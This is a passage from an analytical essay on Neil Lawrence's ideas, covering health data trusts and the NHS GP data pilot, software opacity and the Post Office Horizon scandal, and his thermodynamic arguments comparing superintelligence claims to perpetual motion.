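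Researchers usually ask patients for consent one study at a time, often when the patient is facing a frightening diagnosis. Suppose instead that 100,000 people join a health data trust while they are well, and that its terms allow universities to study their records but forbid selling the records to insurers.

A university then asks for the records of everyone over sixty, to look for early signs of dementia. The trustees check the request against the terms and negotiate conditions, so no patient has to read a contract. The trustees might insist that the university remove names, analyse the records on a secure computer and publish what it finds. If the university breaks the conditions, they can refuse its next request and try to withdraw the records.

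A member who decides that drug companies should also have access can move to a trust that allows it. Leaving has less effect on studies already under way, because the GDPR lets researchers refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair their work.

Something similar could have helped in England in 2021, when NHS Digital announced that it would collect records from general practitioners (GPs) for planning and research unless patients objected. More than a million people opted out within a month, and NHS Digital paused the programme. The lawyer Sarah Devaney, who leads a project on a possible GP data trust, warned that opt-outs on this scale could bias medical research. According to Devaney (2023), the opt-out rate ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London.

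The episode is also some evidence against data trusts. The argument for them is that patients are too weak to bargain without trustees, but a small minority of patients stopped a national programme without any. However, those patients had an unusually simple choice and were dealing with a public body that cared about bad publicity, and neither is true for users of a social network.

### What the pilots did

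Devaney's project was one of three pilots supported by the Data Trusts Initiative, which Lawrence's department at Cambridge hosts. In *AI and Data Trusts*, Lawrence (2022) counted seven research projects and more than 200 researchers and practitioners brought together in the initiative's first 18 months. Gardner (2022) reported that another pilot aimed to help people in the Devon fishing town of Brixham decide together how to use local data. The third, Born in Scotland, was to look after data from a study of pregnant women and their children.

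The GP pilot did the most to find out what patients wanted. It surveyed and interviewed people who had opted out, and held two focus groups with 24 people in total. Clinical Services Journal's *Patients happy to share data but want greater control* describes participants who supported research but disliked companies profiting from their records, and who mistrusted organisations including the NHS. According to the Patient Information Forum, they generally liked the idea of a legal trust and wanted patients among the trustees. Their interest is encouraging, but a discussion among 24 people is weak evidence of how many patients would join.

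The researchers then built an online portal that let people control the use of their records, and tested it with two more focus groups. On the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* page, they say the biggest remaining challenge is teaching people enough about health data to take control of it. This fits the theory poorly, since trustees were supposed to spare people most of that effort. But the participants had asked for continuing control, which requires them to understand the choices.

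In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used the pilot's findings to argue for running a GP data trust as a charitable incorporated organisation, a charity with its own legal identity whose trustees must further its charitable purpose. This structure would suit patients who want to help the NHS, but it differs considerably from the original plan, in which trustees owed their loyalty to the members. Delacroix and Lawrence had warned against settling for a corporate structure because courts can supervise a trust more closely than a corporate body.

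A working data trust of the kind they described is hard to find in 2026. The GP project's page does not report one. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* page for Born in Scotland lists an animation and an infographic from July 2023, and the newest item on the University of Cambridge page of data trust news is the March 2022 announcement of the pilots.

Looser arrangements exist. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a 2021 report from GPAI, an international partnership on AI, includes a survey of 45 people working on data trusts and related projects. The projects typically performed four or five of the six functions that GPAI expected of a data trust. They had most trouble with the role of the trustees, which distinguishes a trust from other ways of pooling data.

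### Objections and replies

Delacroix and Lawrence expect that few people would join a trust at first. Those who did would probably already know the most about data, so trusts might help the people who needed them least. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest publicly funded default trusts, which would enrol anyone who had not chosen another, much as some countries enrol workers in pensions, and would be easy to leave. But the NHS scheme of 2021 also included people by default, and over a million of them objected to that. A default trust would at least have trustees with a duty to put patients first, though it would still have to persuade people of that.

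Trustees would also need pay, and probably insurance in case they let the data leak. The two authors ask whether the state should fund them, as it often funds doctors, and leave the question open. Charging a membership fee instead would put off poorer people, and a commission on each deal would give trustees a reason to approve too many.

Data about one person often reveals something about others. If your sister uploads her genome, she also reveals part of yours, and may reveal that you have different fathers. Delacroix and Lawrence propose family trusts, in which people would place their genetic data for the benefit of their children or other relatives.

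The problem goes beyond families because System Zero learns from whole populations. If someone withdraws their records, a company that has learned from millions of similar people could still guess a good deal about that person from a few details such as age and postcode. A trust's threat to withdraw would therefore put little pressure on a company until the trust represented a large share of its users. The threat would work better in medical research, where scientists need each patient's actual history rather than a guess.

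A report commissioned by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, objected that data is not property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, which need not be rights to a physical thing. A bank account is only a right to be paid by the bank, and people often put bank accounts in trust.

Delacroix and Lawrence concede a practical problem with data trusts. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or go to court for them, but it does not let them hand over their rights to access, move or erase data, the rights a trust most needs. Delacroix and Lawrence think national governments could change this without breaching EU law. Seven years later, *Terms of Care* (2026), a paper on data governance by disability communities, still lists the problem as an obstacle. The law may be even less helpful in the United States, where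 trust law does not allow for such arrangements, according to a critique summarised in The Living Library's *Data Types, Data Doubts, Data Trusts*.

Even where the law allowed a trust, members might struggle to control it. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) objects that suing trustees is slow and expensive, and favours whichever side has more lawyers. Making trustees prove their good conduct helps a member who gets to court, but not one who can't afford to go. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a more useful test, which is whether members can instruct the trustees or can only leave. Delacroix and Lawrence would allow either kind of trust, but a member with nowhere better to go would be much safer in one where members can instruct the trustees.

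### Intellectual debt and the Horizon scandal

By 2024 Lawrence was also worried about software that its own makers did not understand. In *The Open Society and its AI* (2024), he compares these makers to the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, who casts a spell to get his chores done and can't stop it. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls this problem intellectual debt, meaning reliance on systems that work but that nobody can explain.

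Lawrence traces the problem to how companies build large systems. A big program is too complicated for one person, so managers divide it among teams. Each team needs to know only what the neighbouring parts will send it and expect back. This is sensible engineering, but it can leave nobody understanding the whole system. If one team records a payment when a customer presses a button and another records it when the bank confirms the payment, the system can count it twice even though each part passes its own tests.

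His main example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Faults in it made money appear to be missing from branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran those branches of offences such as theft and false accounting, often based on Horizon's figures. Lawrence writes that Fujitsu would never have got away with calling the system robust if its code had been open source, so that anyone could read it.

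Open code would have helped defendants. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not, and defendants had almost no way to get such evidence. A defence expert could have searched the code for faults, and one proven fault would have made the presumption much harder to maintain.

But "never" is too strong. Fujitsu's engineers already knew about some of the faults and kept a log of them. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, although they could. In both cases, people who knew something did not tell the courts, and publishing the code would not have forced them to. Nor would the code alone have shown that a particular branch's shortfall was false. For that, a defendant needed the branch's transaction records and the error log.

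Published code also needs people to check it. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, open-source software that protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before anybody reported it in 2014. Requiring prosecutors to hand over the error log would probably have helped the accused more than open-source code would have.

### Professionals and public policy

Lawrence's other remedy fits Horizon better. He borrows it from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that open societies solve their problems piecemeal, through institutions that can correct their mistakes. Lawrence adds that these institutions depend on professions, and that software has replaced the letters and ledgers with which professionals once kept control. He wants to redesign systems so that a civil administrator can ask how they are working, and he thinks language models that write code could make this affordable. They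 could also add to the debt, since no person has had to understand the code they write.

He returned to the role of professionals in *Beyond Quantification* (September 2025), written with Delacroix and others. Much research tries to make language models give a probability with their answers. *Beyond Quantification* argues that some professional doubts do not fit on such a scale, such as a doctor's about whether to record a suspicion of domestic abuse. It proposes that professions work out together how AI systems should express these doubts. The proposal addresses a danger related to Horizon's faults, that people will trust a figure because a computer produced it, although it would not have exposed the faults themselves.

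Lawrence has given the British government similar advice. As interim chair of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, he wrote a letter supporting a plan to strengthen existing regulators, and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". More recently he has focused on who gets to shape the technology. In a *Financial Times* article from December 2024, summarised by ai@cam, he called for policy that responds to what the public wants and for tools designed with the people who will use them, such as software that frees nurses to spend more time with patients. Montgomery and Lawrence (2025) argued that universities should bring developers together with the people their systems affect.

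Consultation of this kind should produce better software, but it gives people less power than a data trust would. Nurses who helped design a system would still need a way to challenge it if it went wrong after their hospital bought it. The people who ran post office branches reported that Horizon's figures were wrong long before the courts believed them.

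## Superintelligence compared with perpetual motion

Since late 2025 Lawrence has been trying to express his doubts about superintelligence mathematically. Before that he mostly argued by analogy, and he still opens some talks with one about an "artificial general vehicle."

### The artificial general vehicle

Lawrence argues that no intelligence is best for every purpose, just as no vehicle is best for every journey, so AGI is a confused thing to aim for. A bicycle is good for getting across Cambridge, but not for moving a piano or travelling to New York, and a vehicle that could do all three would be worse than a bicycle for crossing Cambridge. He had the phrase on a slide by February 2025, and it opened *The Inaccessible Game*, a talk he gave in Rome in June 2026.

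Lawrence gave fuller reasons for rejecting AGI on *Skin in the game*, a podcast from the investment firm Hg. He thinks it self-evident that a piece of silicon will never be the same as a human intelligence, and that the clever people who expect otherwise have a very simple model of how humans work. He also thinks the idea does harm, because a small business that hears superintelligence will soon make its work irrelevant has little reason to fix its current problems.

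He may well be right about the harm, but a machine can do a person's work without being the same as a person, and it can be general without being the best at everything. *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) treats general intelligence as the use of one set of resources on many different tasks. By that standard, human legs are a general vehicle. They are slow on a road and useless at sea, but they can cope with stairs, fields and a crowded kitchen, and building an artificial pair is not an absurd idea.

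Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in a *Nature* commentary that today's AI systems are already generally intelligent by any reasonable test. Daily Nous describes the commentary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

The analogy also leaves out that intelligence, unlike a vehicle, can make the special tools it lacks. Hardly anyone can multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their head, so people invented calculators. A language model that gets the same multiplication wrong can write and run a short program to do it. A vehicle that could build whatever other vehicle a journey required would be a pretty good general vehicle.

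### A car that needs no fuel

At Norwich Cathedral in February 2026, Lawrence also compared AGI to the philosopher's stone, with which alchemists hoped to turn base metals into gold (*How AI Works and How it will Transform our Lives*, Lawrence 2026). The comparison is awkward because the alchemists' goal was possible, even though their method was wrong. Physicists have since made gold from other metals in particle accelerators, though it cost far more than the gold was worth.

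Perpetual motion is a stronger comparison, since physics rules it out by any method. Lawrence introduced it in the blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (November 2025). He asks readers to imagine a version of 1925 in which the stock market is soaring and every big carmaker is spending heavily to be the first to sell a car that needs no fuel. He wonders whether the billions that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, is investing in superintelligence are the modern equivalent. Lawrence has no doubt that AI will change the world as much as the car did, but he is equally sure that promising superintelligence is "just as silly" as promising perpetual motion.

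A footnote then narrows the claim considerably. Strictly speaking, Lawrence writes, the equivalent of perpetual motion is investing in a "superintelligence singularity".

Bostrom's superintelligence only has to be far better than people, so it is like a car that goes twice as fast as any other, which is a hard engineering problem but not an impossible one. If a singularity requires a machine to go on improving itself without limit, it is more like a car that needs no fuel, which is impossible. But a runaway process that stopped at a thousand times human ability would break no law of physics, and it would still be what Bostrom was worried about.

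### Maxwell's demon

Lawrence connects intelligence with the laws of physics through a puzzle that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell devised in 1867. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls, so you cannot run an engine just by drawing heat from the air around it.

Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a tiny door. A demon watches the molecules and opens the door to let fast ones through to the right and slow ones through to the left, so the right side gets hotter and the left side colder. An engine could run on the temperature difference. The demon seems to have got useful energy from nothing but information and good decisions.

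One way out of the puzzle is to look at the demon's memory. It has to record something about each molecule before it decides, and if it is to go on working for ever it must eventually wipe the records to make room. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that wiping a memory always gives off heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on that scale, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This energy requirement cancels whatever the demon gained by sorting, so the second law still holds.

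Lawrence concludes that intelligence has a thermodynamic cost, and he hopes to find a law that limits it as the second law limits engines.

### The inaccessible game

A few days before the post, Lawrence released *The Inaccessible Game* (2025), a paper with his first attempt at the mathematics. He admits there that his book's idea of an information topography was a metaphor "without mathematical teeth". The paper describes a game with no players, like John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules repeatedly update a grid of cells. Lawrence's game uses a set of probabilities instead of a grid, and he wants its rules to come from entropy alone.

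He took three of his four axioms from John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster, who worked out in 2011 how to measure the information that a process loses. Suppose you draw a playing card at random and then forget everything about it except the suit. You have lost 3.7 bits. If you then forget the suit and remember only the colour, you lose one more. The first axiom requires losses like these to add up, so going straight from the card to its colour must lose 4.7 bits. Under the second, if a fair coin decides which of two processes happens, the loss is the average of the two. The third requires that a small change to a process should make only a small change to the loss. Baez and his colleagues proved that, apart from the choice of units, only one measure obeys all three:

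information lost = entropy before − entropy after

The fourth axiom is Lawrence's own. He wants a system so isolated that no outsider can get information out of it or put any in, and he expresses this by fixing the total entropy of the parts. Write *h₁*, *h₂* and so on for the uncertainty about each part taken alone, and *H* for the uncertainty about the whole system, its joint entropy. Then

*h₁* + *h₂* + … = *C*

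where *C* never changes. The whole can be less uncertain than the sum of its parts, because the parts may carry information about one another. Lawrence calls the difference the multi-information, *I*, so the axiom becomes

*I* + *H* = *C*

He then adds a rule of motion under which *H* rises as fast as the fourth axiom allows. Since the total is fixed, *I* must fall by the same amount, and the parts gradually lose their connection with one another.

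Two yes-or-no variables are enough to show this. Each is a fair coin toss on its own, so each has an entropy of one bit and *C* is 2.

| The two variables | *H* | *I* | *I* + *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agree nine times in ten | 1.47 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Are independent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

There are two equally likely outcomes, or one bit of uncertainty, if the variables always agree, and four, or two bits, if they are independent. The game moves down the table, from agreement towards independence. Lawrence calls the game inaccessible because someone who could measure only the uncertainty of each variable separately would see no change.

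He uses these ingredients to derive equations of motion with two parts. One part shuffles information reversibly, like a swinging pendulum, and the other increases entropy, like the friction that slows the pendulum. Physicists already use a framework of this kind, called GENERIC, but they normally have to construct the two parts by hand to make them fit together. In Lawrence's game, the fourth axiom produces most of this fit, but not all of it. When he tested a mass on a spring, one of the conditions for the reversible part held only in a specially symmetrical case.

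He also finds that in very large systems, under certain conditions, fixing the parts' total entropy has much the same effect as fixing the energy. This lets him derive Landauer's principle. That is a good sign for the framework, but it gives no new limit, since Landauer reached the principle without it.

### What the game assumes

Lawrence says openly that he postulated both the fourth axiom and the rule of motion, and that he restricted the game to a mathematically convenient family of probability distributions without yet showing that he had to. In the first paper, the direction in which entropy rises fastest depends on his choice of coordinates, and he replaced that part in the second.

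The fourth axiom is the most open to challenge. In textbook physics, the exact joint entropy of a perfectly isolated system stays constant, while the entropies of its parts change as they become correlated. Lawrence nearly reverses this, fixing the sum of the parts' entropies while the joint entropy rises. He can set whatever rules he likes in his own game, but this one makes the results harder to apply to real machines. He told an audience in October 2026 that he had never seen a constraint like it, and that if it was flawed, "everything else I've done collapses".

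Even if this holds, it is not yet a theorem about intelligence. The game has no agent with a goal and no measure of how well a goal is achieved, so nobody can yet use its terms to state, let alone prove, that intelligence has an upper limit.

### An entangled start

The first paper left a problem about how the game begins. If *H* always rises, the natural starting point is *H* = 0, with all of *C* in the form of multi-information. For the two variables in the table, that would mean *I* = 2. But the table starts at *H* = 1. It can't start lower under Shannon's entropy, the kind that the first three axioms single out, because you can't be certain about a pair of coins while being uncertain about each one.

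In *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2026) gets round this by switching to the entropy that John von Neumann devised for quantum mechanics. Two particles can be entangled so that the pair is in a completely definite state while each particle, measured alone, behaves like a fair coin. Each particle then has one bit of entropy and the pair has none, so *H* = 0 and *I* = 2. Lawrence uses this entropy because he needs a mathematics in which a whole can be more certain than its parts. He isn't suggesting that brains or chatbots are quantum machines.

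In the same paper, Lawrence measures the game's time by the entropy produced, because a sealed system has no access to an outside clock. If one tick is one bit, the entangled pair's game lasts two ticks.

In April Lawrence published a second argument for quantum entropy, *The No Barber Principle* (2026). The title refers to Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and only those, so asking whether he shaves himself leads to a contradiction. Lawrence wants the game to run without an outside referee to settle such questions. In the standard version of the paradox, a rule has to apply to itself, so it is used twice, as the rule and as its own input. This requires copying, and an unknown quantum state cannot in general be copied. He describes his arguments as "informal, but suggestive".

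Lawrence says that the restriction covers only the rules of the game and that systems inside it may behave differently, so he is not arguing against AI that rewrites itself. A computer inside the game could presumably copy its own code as easily as one outside.

### Laplace's demon and gremlin

*Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, a post from January 2026, deals more directly with intelligence. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle, and could analyse them all. Nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. People now call this intellect Laplace's demon. Lawrence points out that Laplace brought it up only to explain, two pages later, that we are nothing like it and need probability to deal with our ignorance. Lawrence calls that ignorance Laplace's gremlin.

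The demon needs laws, data and computing power, and Lawrence asks whether any of these might be irreducible. He takes the word from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who argued that for some processes, the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to work through all of them. Lawrence asks whether something similar in the laws or the data would give us an impossibility theorem for intelligences like the demon. "I don't know," he answers, "but I'm having fun playing with the idea!" He adds that the ideas are "only suggestive".

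A theorem like that would be interesting, but it would only rule out a machine that predicts everything, which hardly anyone who worries about superintelligence expects. Lawrence had already argued in 2016 that errors compound in long predictions, and the best reply to both arguments is that a machine that predicts imperfectly can still predict much better than we do.

Lawrence's reason for building the game is more promising. He suspects that a proper account of intelligence must involve time, energy and information together, but he has found it hard to put all three on the same scale. If the game eventually provided that scale, it might be possible to calculate how much a machine's decisions can improve with each extra joule or second. If those improvements shrank rapidly, that would be a real argument against a singularity.

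### How far away is the ceiling?

Lawrence claims that superintelligence violates fundamental physical law, just as perpetual motion does. He made the claim in *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, a March 2026 talk at a meeting in memory of David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist who liked to test big claims with simple arithmetic. He bases it on four limits, listed on a slide titled "Why Superintelligence Claims Fail": a machine cannot learn infinitely fast, its memory is finite, its computing uses energy, and it cannot be perfectly efficient.

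All four limits are real, but they apply to people too. Under the limit on learning, for example, if you estimate a coin's bias from 10,000 tosses, your typical error will be about half a percentage point. Halving it takes four times as many tosses, however clever you are. But a machine that can watch a billion tosses will estimate the bias far more accurately than you can. To show that superintelligence is impossible, Lawrence would need a limit that machines hit at or near the human level.

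The arithmetic on Lawrence's own slides suggests that the brain is far from the energy limit. At his lower estimate of 10¹⁵ brain operations a second, with each operation erasing one bit, Landauer's minimum is about 100 joules a year. The brain uses about 600 million joules a year, about six million times the minimum, though the slide rounds this to one million. At his higher estimate of 10¹⁸, the brain uses about 6,000 times the minimum, or about a hundred times if each operation erases 64 bits.

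The law therefore allows a machine between a hundred and several million times as efficient as a brain. The machine doesn't have to be efficient, because its owner can give it more power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Lawrence conceded in 2016 that the ceiling is probably far above present human ability, and nothing in the game lowers it.

Lawrence has since become more careful. In his Rome talk in June, he left out the slide on why superintelligence claims fail and kept only the question "Same fundamental impossibility?" His March and June slides listed "promises of perpetual motion cars" under 1925, as if carmakers had made such promises. In October, in *Information and Intelligence*, a talk to a student society at Pembroke College, he changed the line to "Motor vehicles (no perpetual motion)". He concluded that talk by presenting the game as a framework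 for studying isolated information, without making any claim about intelligence.

Lawrence also told the Pembroke audience that impossibilities are much more robust than predictions. This is true of the second law of thermodynamics, which no one has managed to violate, but he does not yet have an equivalent for intelligence.

### Tests from chess and mathematics

AI has already provided some tests of where the ceiling lies. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today's programs are far stronger. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That score was enough for a gold medal.

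Machines play chess far better than any human, so no physical limit holds them to roughly human ability at every task. Lawrence never said there was such a limit, but a reader who had heard that superintelligence was as silly as perpetual motion might understandably expect one.

Landauer's principle applies to this kind of work, as it does to any other computation, but it makes no practical difference. Suppose a company sets 10,000 AI agents to work on a mathematical problem for 100 hours, which amounts to more than a century of work for one agent. If each used a kilowatt, they would use about as much energy as 6,000 human brains use in a year. At 10 pence a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost £100,000, which a large company could easily afford.

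Success at chess and mathematics does not prove that one machine can outperform people at everything. Both suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check the result and try again many times. Nobody can check a plan for reorganising a hospital that way, and the staff would not accept thousands of trial reorganisations.

Lawrence's narrower argument, against the singularity, also stands. Evidence against it would have to show AI continually speeding up its own improvement, with no sign of levelling off. Winning a game or solving a fixed problem, however hard, does not test that.
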